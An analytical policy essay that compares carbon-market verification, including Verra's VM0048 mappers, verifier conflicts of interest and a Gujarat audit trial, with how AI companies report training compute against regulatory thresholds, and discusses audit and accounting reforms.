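In spring 2025 Verra invited bids to produce more maps for VM0048. It barred project developers from applying and planned to choose two to four mappers by the end of June. It did not announce its choices until May 2026, when it named Agresta, Space Intelligence, and a partnership between TerraCarbon and the Clark Center for Geospatial Analytics. Staff of TerraCarbon and Clark University had written the algorithm that the maps use.

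Each mapper has a five-year, non-exclusive agreement. Verra consults the mappers and assigns them jurisdictions as the work progresses. For example, Space Intelligence will map the next baseline period for Mato Grosso, and TerraCarbon and the Clark centre will do the same for Pará. Developers in either state cannot pick the mapper or replace one whose map gives their project a low baseline.

Mappers receive part of the fee that developers pay for their allocations, and Verra keeps the rest. The split is the same for all three mappers, but Verra's announcements do not give the percentages. Verra's *New Project Activity Data Allocation (PADA) Fee for REDD Projects* sets the fee at $10,000 plus $0.25 per hectare, up to $150,000. The 50,000-hectare example project would pay $22,500 whether its baseline was 150 or 500 hectares of clearing a year.

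A developer that hires its own consultant, by contrast, can take its next job elsewhere if the forecast is disappointing, so a consultant known for high baselines is likely to get more work. Verra expects that, for many projects, its fee will be lower than the cost of setting a baseline, so an independent baseline need not cost developers more.

Mappers may still have a reason, though a weaker one, to prefer high baselines. They earn more when more developers buy allocations, and developers are less likely to buy if a map makes their projects unviable. Suppose ten projects of 50,000 hectares could be viable in a state under a generous map but only four under a strict one. The fees would total $225,000 under the generous map and $90,000 under the strict one. VM0048's accuracy tests and outside reviews make it hard for mappers to act on this incentive, but a fixed price per map would remove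 it.

Mappers could also have developers as clients. Verra barred developers from bidding, but its notice did not mention companies that advise them, although the contracts may restrict such work.

### What Verra earns from credits

Verra says it relies primarily on fees. Verra (2026) charges developers $0.23 for each tonne of reductions they claim, after contributions to the buffer pool. In the earlier example, VM0048 cut a project's credits from 200,000 to 25,000 a year. Ignoring the buffer pool, Verra's levy on that project would fall from $46,000 a year to $5,750. Its share of a $22,500 mapping fee would not come close to making up that loss, so Verra does not seem to have designed the method to maximise its short-term income. But it may have expected to lose even more if buyers stopped trusting its credits.

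Until 2025 Verra charged its levy on credits issued. It now charges on tonnes claimed, to encourage developers to submit accurate requests. If a developer claims 100,000 tonnes and Verra approves only 50,000, the levy is still $23,000, or $0.46 per credit issued, so Verra no longer loses levy income when it cuts a claim in half. But developers pay only when they request the credits, so Verra appears to collect no levy if it rejects a claim entirely. Verra also still earns more from methodologies that allow larger claims.

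Verra also charges $0.02 each time someone transfers, retires or cancels a credit, with a few exceptions. Developers can pay up to $50,000 for a faster decision on a verification, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra offers fast-track carbon project verification approval for up to $50,000* (2025). The payment doesn't guarantee approval, but it gives Verra more income from the companies it regulates.

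Developers also have a strong voice in Verra's rules. According to Verra, they made up 51% of the 81 respondents to the final consultation on Version 5 of its carbon programme, while verifiers made up 6%. But Verra now leads the drafting of most new carbon methodologies, which reduces the influence of outside organisations with projects of their own.

### Who funds the rule-setters

The ICVCM's rules, described in its *Our funders*, give donors no power, rights or privileges in return for their funding. An earlier ICVCM donor list included the Bezos Earth Fund, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the High Tide Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Google.org gave $2m, according to Keating's *Google's philanthropy arm donates $2m to Integrity Council*. Google also buys carbon credits, so a buyer's charity helped to fund the organisation that judges those credits. By May 2026 the ICVCM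 listed Google.org and the Bezos Earth Fund as former funders.

The ICVCM's conflict-of-interest policy, dated February 2026, forbids its board, expert panel and staff from using their positions to advance their other interests (ICVCM (2026)). According to the ICVCM's *How we are governed*, board members must stay out of any discussion or decision in which they have a conflict, and the ICVCM considers conflicts separately for each programme and methodology.

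Oeko-Institut's *Support of the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market* lists the ICVCM as the funder of the institute's work for the expert panel, but the institute still opposed the forest approvals.

The UN's Supervisory Body has a financial link to the projects it regulates, because the Glasgow rules set aside a share of the proceeds from Article 6.4 projects to cover the mechanism's administrative costs. The rules also require the body's members to declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from any work those conflicts affect.

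### Verifiers still work for developers

In most crediting programmes, developers choose their verifiers and pay them directly, according to ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026). The report gives the views of a working group on verifiers, and the ICVCM has not adopted those views as policy.

Version 5 of Verra's rules, released in December 2025, does not appear to change who pays, but it does set out how Verra can discipline verifiers. Under the *VCS Program Guide*, Verra can inspect a verifier's files, visit its offices and watch it carry out an audit. If the work is poor, Verra can demand an explanation and a plan to correct it, inform the organisation that accredited the verifier, or suspend the verifier from some or all types of project. A suspended verifier pays $10,000 to apply for reinstatement. Verra announces suspensions on its website, but the rules do not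 show how often it uses these powers. Most Version 5 changes will apply to all projects from 1 January 2027, according to the *VCS Version 5 Template Training Deck*.

Other programmes also sanction or monitor their verifiers. ART bars a verifier with a high-severity problem from issuing opinions or starting new work until it resolves the problem. Gold Standard scores every audit report and closely monitors a verifier's first five jobs. But programmes may hesitate to suspend a large verifier because few others could replace it. In 2025 the ICVCM counted about 80 verifiers across 14 programmes, and only 11 had approval from five or more programmes. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, ten verifiers did about 99% of the verifications in a recent reporting period.

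If a developer's fraud, negligence or mistake leads to excess credits, Verra can make the developer compensate for them, usually for up to six years after it issues the credits. The guide does not impose the same duty on verifiers. The working group recommended that verifiers share responsibility for severe over-crediting, possibly including restitution, unless the methodology was at fault. Neither Verra's rule nor this recommendation would clearly have covered Kariba, where the developer and verifiers appear to have followed an approved methodology.

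The working group also proposed several limits on the commercial relationship:

- Verifiers would collect a large part of their fee before reaching a conclusion and declare that no payment depended on a favourable one.
- Programmes would restrict how often the same verifier, or the same individual auditor, could check a project.
- Verifiers could not advise clients whose projects they audit, even through an affiliated company.
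- Developers could not change verifiers while problems found in an audit remained unresolved.

Paying verifiers early weakens their incentive to approve the current report, but they may still want the developer to hire them again. Rotation limits repeat work on a single project, but it is less effective if developers talk to each other, because a verifier with a reputation for leniency can find new clients.

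The working group discussed having programmes pay verifiers but did not recommend it. Participants argued that changing the payer would not remove every conflict and could create new ones. The objection is reasonable because Verra also earns more from larger claims. But the group included verifiers, programmes and developers, so many of its members benefited from the existing arrangement. The group's report cited no trial of programmes paying verifiers.

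### The trial in Gujarat

Such a trial does exist for pollution audits. Since 1996, many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the others in the old one.

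The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants in the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks or so.
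4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also remeasured pollution at plants in the old system. About 56% of their readings met the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' did. Auditors had evidently been inventing results that would make plants look compliant without attracting attention.

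The new system reduced the gap between reported and measured compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Compliance rose by less than three percentage points, which was also not statistically significant, probably because many of the plants that improved had been far above the limits. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator reserved its harshest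 penalties for plants that far exceeded the limits, which gave their owners a reason to act on accurate reports.

### What the trial can and cannot tell carbon markets

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They also argued that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody rechecks the readings, and random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

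The system for VM0048's mappers has some of these features, while the system for verifiers has few:

| | Who chooses them | How they are paid | Who rechecks their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's baseline consultant | Developer | By the developer | Verifier hired by the developer |
| Verra's mappers | Verra | Share of a fee based on project area | Outside reviewer hired by Verra |
| Verifiers | Normally the developer | By the developer | Programme reviews reports and watches some audits |
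| Auditors in Gujarat's new system | Random assignment | Fixed fee from a central pool, later adjusted for accuracy | Independent engineers remeasure 20% of readings |

The Gujarat results apply most directly to quantities that a second team can measure again. It can count cleared plots on satellite images, remeasure trees or visit households to see which stove they use. Random assignment and repeat checks could therefore make a developer's monitoring report more reliable. They would have been especially useful in Myanmar if a second team could have worked there safely.

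Nobody can remeasure a baseline two weeks later, and independence would not help a verifier who has to apply a bad methodology. The trial therefore supports taking the choice of verifier away from developers more strongly than it supports taking forecasts away from them.

Research on credit ratings is more relevant to forecasts, because a rating is a judgement about whether a borrower will repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The study was observational, so other differences between the agencies or companies may have contributed, but it suggests that payment can influence forecasts as well as measurements.

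No later randomised trial appears to have tested assigned or centrally paid verifiers in a carbon market. Verra could test part of the idea by paying its mappers a bonus for accuracy. At the end of a baseline period, it would compare the clearing they predicted with what happened in forests without carbon projects.

That would be harder to do fairly than in Gujarat. The engineers there measured the same pollution as the auditors, usually within days of the audit. A mapper's forecast covers six years, during which a new government or a jump in beef prices could make a careful map look inaccurate. Ranking mappers against each other would partly reward whoever received the most stable jurisdictions. Verra could reduce this problem by having two mappers forecast the same jurisdiction, but it would have to pay for both maps.

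## Which parts of an AI compute report are estimates, and who sets them?

An AI company calculates its model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Like a forest developer's baseline, this number affects how regulators treat the company that calculates it. A carbon developer earns more from a high baseline, whereas an AI company just above a legal threshold could avoid obligations by reporting a lower total.

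Training compute is calculated by multiplying, so a 10% error in one factor changes the total by 10%, whereas the subtraction used to calculate carbon credits magnifies errors. A 10% error makes no legal difference to a model far above the threshold, but it can decide whether the rules apply to a model close to it.

### Why laws count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A company can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. Because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly affects developers with a lot of money. Third parties such as cloud providers might also be able to check the figure.

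Because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and updating it regularly, rather than treating it as a fixed measure of ability. They also warn that some recent gains in capability come from computation after training, when a model works through a problem before answering.

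### The current thresholds

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | Not law |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the obligations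 apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated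 regulatory threshold a looming test*). The EU amended the AI Act in May, but no change to the threshold appears to have been announced since.

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't prescribe a method for calculating compute or require them to publish the total. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely.

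Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

### Two ways to calculate the total

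The Commission's guidelines describe two standard methods. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves on average. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

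Suppose a company trains a model for 50 days (4.32 million seconds) on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

at 40% utilisation: 5,000 × 4,320,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴

at 50% utilisation: 5,000 × 4,320,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.50 ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁵

The first total is below the EU threshold and the second is above it. The result changes at a utilisation of about 46%.

A company can measure utilisation once training is under way, but it has to forecast it beforehand, and outsiders usually have to guess. In one of its own examples, the Commission assumed 50% utilisation because a published description of a language model gave 370,000 chip-hours but apparently no utilisation figure. This produced an estimate of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas 40% would have produced about 5.3 × 10²³.

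A company can get peak speed wrong because a chip performs more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers. The guidelines count every operation equally, regardless of precision. For example, a company might train with 8-bit numbers on a chip that handles them twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If it then enters the 16-bit peak speed with a utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak, it will report half the true total.

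The second method starts from the model. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) for every piece of text, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵.

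The formula counts a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the guidelines had 61 billion different tokens but went through them 164 times, so the Commission used about 10 trillion. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, the formula takes the number of active parameters, because the full number would give far too high a total.

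### What the guidelines leave to the company

A company may choose any estimation method, as long as in its "best judgement" the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must record its assumptions and uncertainties. Its notification must describe the method and give the total to two significant figures, but doesn't need an auditor's opinion. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

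The 30% margin covers the whole disagreement in the 5,000-chip example. If the company estimates 8.6 × 10²⁴, the true total could be anywhere from 6.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.12 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the figure for 50% utilisation. The company could therefore honestly report a total below the threshold and meet the accuracy standard even if the true total is above the threshold. Unlike VM0048 and the Article 6.4 baseline standard, the guidelines require no adjustment for uncertainty.

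This does not allow a company to report 40% when it knows the figure is 50%, since it would no longer be using its best judgement. The guidelines also require a company whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute during and after training, so an optimistic forecast should last only until the company has measurements. The company has more lasting discretion over which operations to count.

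### What counts as training

The AI Act's threshold is based on cumulative compute. The Commission's general rule is that companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines also list several inclusions and exceptions, some of which can move a model across the threshold.

Companies often train a model on synthetic data, such as text that another model has written. Under the guidelines, a company must count the compute used to generate this data, including data it later discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose the company in the example, with 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, had a 200-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Generating all of them took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which raises the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵. If the company wrongly counted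 only the text it kept, it would report about 8.8 × 10²⁴. Publishing the dataset could also lower the total, because public data is exempt.

Companies need not count experiments that produced only lessons for their staff, or failed attempts to generate synthetic data. The guidelines are less clear about a run that goes wrong partway through. Suppose a company discards five of its 50 days of training and resumes from an earlier saved copy. At 50% utilisation, counting all 50 days gives 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting only the 45 useful days gives 9.7 × 10²⁴. The company could argue that the lost days contributed nothing to the finished model. The choice of method could also decide the question without anyone noticing, because a hardware calculation based on total running time includes the lost days, while a calculation based on the tokens in the final run leaves them out.

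To save memory, a company may discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The guidelines exclude this extra work. If a company recalculates everything, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations counts as 9 × 10²⁴.

In distillation, a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, and it does not have to count the compute used to train the parent. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore stay below the threshold even if much of its ability comes from a parent trained with ten times as much compute.

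The Commission treats everything a company does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model, even after release, so fine-tuning can push the model over the threshold months later. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a revised one. A company might avoid adding the two totals together by counting a major update as a separate model, although the Commission's broad definition is meant to prevent this.

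| Part of the calculation | How certain it is | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold | Fixed | Legislators; the Commission can amend the EU's |
| What counts | Partly open to interpretation | The Commission; the company in unlisted cases |
| Method | A free choice in the EU | Company |
| Chips and running time | Recorded | Company |
| Peak speed | Published, but varies with precision | Chip maker; company selects the figure |
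| Utilisation | Forecast before training, then measurable | Company |
| Parameters and tokens | Recorded | Company |
| Size of the error | Judged, with a limit of 30% in the EU | Company |

Most of the inputs to a compute report are facts that a company can look up in its own records, unlike a forest baseline, which nobody can observe. This makes training compute easier to audit than avoided deforestation, provided the auditor can see the records and the rules settle what to count. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

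### How close do outsiders get?

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a widely used database of training compute. Epoch applies the same two formulas when developers have disclosed enough information, and otherwise relies on indirect evidence such as a developer's hardware or a model's test scores. By its own account, even its most confident estimates could be off by roughly a factor of three in either direction. The true value behind an estimate of 10²⁵ could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, which is too wide a range to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

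Anthropic recently gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

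In that discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, reconsidered the assumptions behind that figure. Nesov had worked partly from the profit margin on selling access to the models. The revised guess assumes that the chips running the models achieve a lower utilisation, which makes a smaller model consistent with the same margin. Nesov also halved the assumed number of training tokens per parameter. Putting both sets of assumptions into the second formula gives:

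| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Neither change is extreme, but together they cut the estimate by about three quarters. Nesov assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so a smaller model lowers the total through both its parameters and its tokens. The revision moves the estimate from above California's threshold to below it.

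Anthropic's disclosure covers most of the company's 2026 releases, but it does not show that outsiders overestimate every model. Nesov thinks the company's largest releases that year probably did exceed 10²⁶ FLOPs. That may also explain why Sacks, only days before the disclosure, put leading models at around 10²⁷, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

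Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic can't confirm this, since AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors.

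## Which carbon-market reforms could work for compute reporting?

Unlike a carbon baseline, a finished training run leaves chip logs, bills and electricity records. Independent access to those records may therefore matter more than an independent estimate, so some carbon reforms suit compute reporting much better than others.

Writers on AI policy have mostly drawn on fields other than carbon markets. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) draws on emissions trading, but it proposes an annual limit on the operations companies use to serve customers, not a check on reports of training compute. It favors a cap because credit schemes, which measure companies against a baseline, do not limit total emissions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses financial accounting as its model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites financial auditing and European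 aviation certification. The comparisons below between carbon reforms and compute reports are inferences from the carbon record, not claims from the AI literature.

### A common counting method

In the EU, a company can choose its own method for estimating compute, and experts disagree about which operations to count. A regulator could settle both questions by requiring all companies to use the same method.

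Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its main training run, 1 × 10²⁴ on generating private synthetic data and 1 × 10²⁴ on failed experiments:

| Whose rules | Synthetic data | Failed experiments | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | Left out | Left out | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission | Counted | Left out | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues | Counted | Counted | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

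Only the last total exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although all three describe the same work and contain no measurement error. Forest developers could similarly choose among four approved methodologies, and a single method would remove that choice.

Experts also disagree about whether to exempt safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that a company undertakes only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against this because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. A rule without exemptions is easier to audit, since logs record what the chips did but not why.

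Companies that have to follow the method may also help to write it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published counting rules in its *Issue Brief*. These rules exclude discarded versions of a model and let developers choose a method to suit the context. The rules also allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, so a company that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP could leave out 4.5% of its operations and report 9.9 × 10²⁴. Casper and colleagues criticise several of the Forum's rules, but Erben and colleagues based their guidance for the EU on them and described them as a consensus among several leading developers.

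Carbon markets offer a precedent for interested parties helping to write the rules, since Wildlife Works co-wrote the methodology that its own project used. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability* (2025) argues that companies with conflicts of interest, including large oil and gas firms, still heavily influence reform bodies such as the ICVCM. An interested party can still be right on the substance. For example, the Forum and the Commission both leave recomputation, which only saves memory, out of their compute counts. Erben and colleagues recommended against counting private synthetic data, but the Commission counts it, so it did not simply adopt the advice it received.

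A new counting method could prompt companies to rush to finish work under the old one. When Verra replaced its forest methodologies, several developers started one more verification under the old rules. An AI company might likewise rush to finish a model before stricter rules apply. A regulator could prevent this by applying new rules to every model still on sale, because a company can recalculate a model's old compute total from stored records. This works only if the company kept the right records, since it can't add failed experiments later if nobody logged them.

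The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend would solve much of this problem. If a company lists its main run, synthetic data and experiments separately, the regulator can change what counts without asking for new data.

### Default values for utilisation

A regulator could also set the value of an input, much as the ICVCM limited the non-renewable fraction that cookstove projects could use. Utilisation is the obvious candidate. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60% for most language model training, which gives a range of 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the earlier example of 5,000 chips running for 50 days.

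A default utilisation rate in the middle of the range would create the same problem as California's regional forest averages. With a default of 40%, a company that achieved 55% would report 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it had used 1.19 × 10²⁵. If the default were optional, companies with high utilisation would choose it and those with low utilisation would report their own measurements, so the errors would not cancel out.

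A default of 60% would avoid most of this. A company that achieved only 30% would have to report double its true total, unless it let somebody check its logs. The default would mainly encourage companies to open their records.

Defaults make more sense before training, when utilisation is still a forecast, than afterwards, when a measurement is better than any default. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. At that stage a company could choose an optimistic figure, much as forest developers did, and a default set by someone else would limit its discretion.

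### Rounding up

VM0048 and the Article 6.4 standard lower an uncertain baseline because developers gain from a high one. A company that wants to stay below a compute threshold gains from a low total, so the equivalent rule would raise it. If C is the company's estimate and u is its uncertainty, the regulator would compare the threshold with:

adjusted total = C × (1 + u)

Adding the 30% error that the Commission allows would raise an estimate of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.12 × 10²⁵, putting the model above the threshold. If the company could show that its error was at most 5%, the adjusted total would be 9.0 × 10²⁴ and the model would stay below the threshold. This would give companies close to the threshold a reason to measure carefully.

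They would also have a reason to understate their uncertainty, which is the main weakness of the Article 6.4 cut. A regulator could avoid this by setting u itself, based on the type of evidence. It might use 30% for a forecast, 15% for a total from the company's own logs and 5% if an auditor has checked that total.

One published recommendation would round in the wrong direction. Erben and colleagues want companies to make two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters and training data, and combine them using the harmonic mean. This is always lower than the ordinary average unless the two estimates are equal. Suppose the estimates are 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twofold gap that Erben and colleagues consider possible without any dishonesty:

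| How the regulator combines them | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Ordinary average | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Higher estimate | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Article 6.4 standard compares two baselines and uses the one that gives the developer fewer credits. The equivalent in compute reporting would be to use the higher of two estimates. Erben and colleagues take a similar approach when a company runs work at different levels of precision on the same chips and can't separate it. They would use the peak speed of the smallest number format, even though this may overstate the total.

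Rounding up works only if the regulator knows which error benefits the company. A company might prefer a high total if it wants investors to see it as a leader. If a rule limited how much compute a company could use to make models more capable, the company would gain by describing that work as safety research. The regulator would have to count work towards the limit whenever its purpose was in doubt.

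### Letting outsiders read the logs

Comparing two estimates can expose mistakes, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect fraud, because the company supplies the data for both. The Article 6.4 check on business-as-usual emissions has the same weakness. To verify the data directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

Several recent proposals would give outsiders more access. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. It would record each job's chip-hours, chip type and time, along with details such as the code and data for research jobs. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. The aim is to show how much compute goes into improving capabilities,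 but an auditor could also use the database to add up the chip-hours used for a single model.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the auditor must check both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. Lifland and Dean and Larsen all published their arguments through the AI Futures Project, so these are not independent endorsements.

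As a spot check, the proposal would have each disclosure describe a sample of the projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, for example 30, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. The sample helps only if the auditor reads the code, because a company that has mislabelled a project can also misdescribe it.

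Under VM0048, Verra stopped letting developers set their own baselines but left them to count the cleared forest, and the credits became more sensitive to that count. Even with complete logs, an auditor of compute use would similarly depend on the company's labels to tell whether a job counts as training, research or customer service.

The two kinds of evasion that worry Dean and Larsen most are mislabelled work and compute outside the company. They argue that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Larsen and Dean (2026) add in a blog post that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

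Chips could eventually produce some of the evidence themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that sign measurements of the work they do, which would make it harder for a company to edit its logs. But a signed record would not determine whether an experiment counts towards a model's compute total.

### Choosing the auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors' pay not depend on an audit's result. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. The ICVCM's working group on verifiers recommended some of the same measures, but these measures would not stop an auditor from wanting repeat business.

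AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting AI developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. It responds to proposals, including one from Gillian Hadfield, for governments to license private organisations that compete to certify developers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Insurers would then have good reason to study how dangerous a model is, but less reason to check whether its training took 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since the difference hardly affects the damage they might have to pay for.

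Carbon audits show how much room an auditor may have to favour a client. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that Giles, who wrote a University of Pennsylvania Law School paper on the subject, counted more than 100 judgments by auditors in a single audit. Verra called the paper's conclusions "problematic" because its sources do not identify auditing as the fundamental problem.

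A compute audit should involve fewer judgments than a carbon audit, because chip-hours and running times are already on record. The auditor's conflict of interest would matter most in deciding which compute counts. The Gujarat trial suggests a stronger arrangement, in which the regulator assigns auditors, pays them from a common fund and has a second team recheck some of their work. Compute logs are better suited to rechecking than forest baselines are, because a second auditor can repeat the calculation from the same data.

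### Making the reports add up

Under VM0048, the baselines of all projects in a jurisdiction share one total. The compute equivalent, which researchers call compute accounting, is to check whether a company's declared chip uses add up to what the chips could have done. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), declared uses should ideally account for 100% of the compute.

Suppose a company has 100,000 of the chips from the earlier example. Over 90 days they could run for 216 million chip-hours. The company can account for 186 million, including idle time. At 40% utilisation, the missing 30 million would be enough for a training run of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the EU threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, an auditor would have to account for all but 7 million chip-hours, or about 97% of the total. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve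 would be too large.

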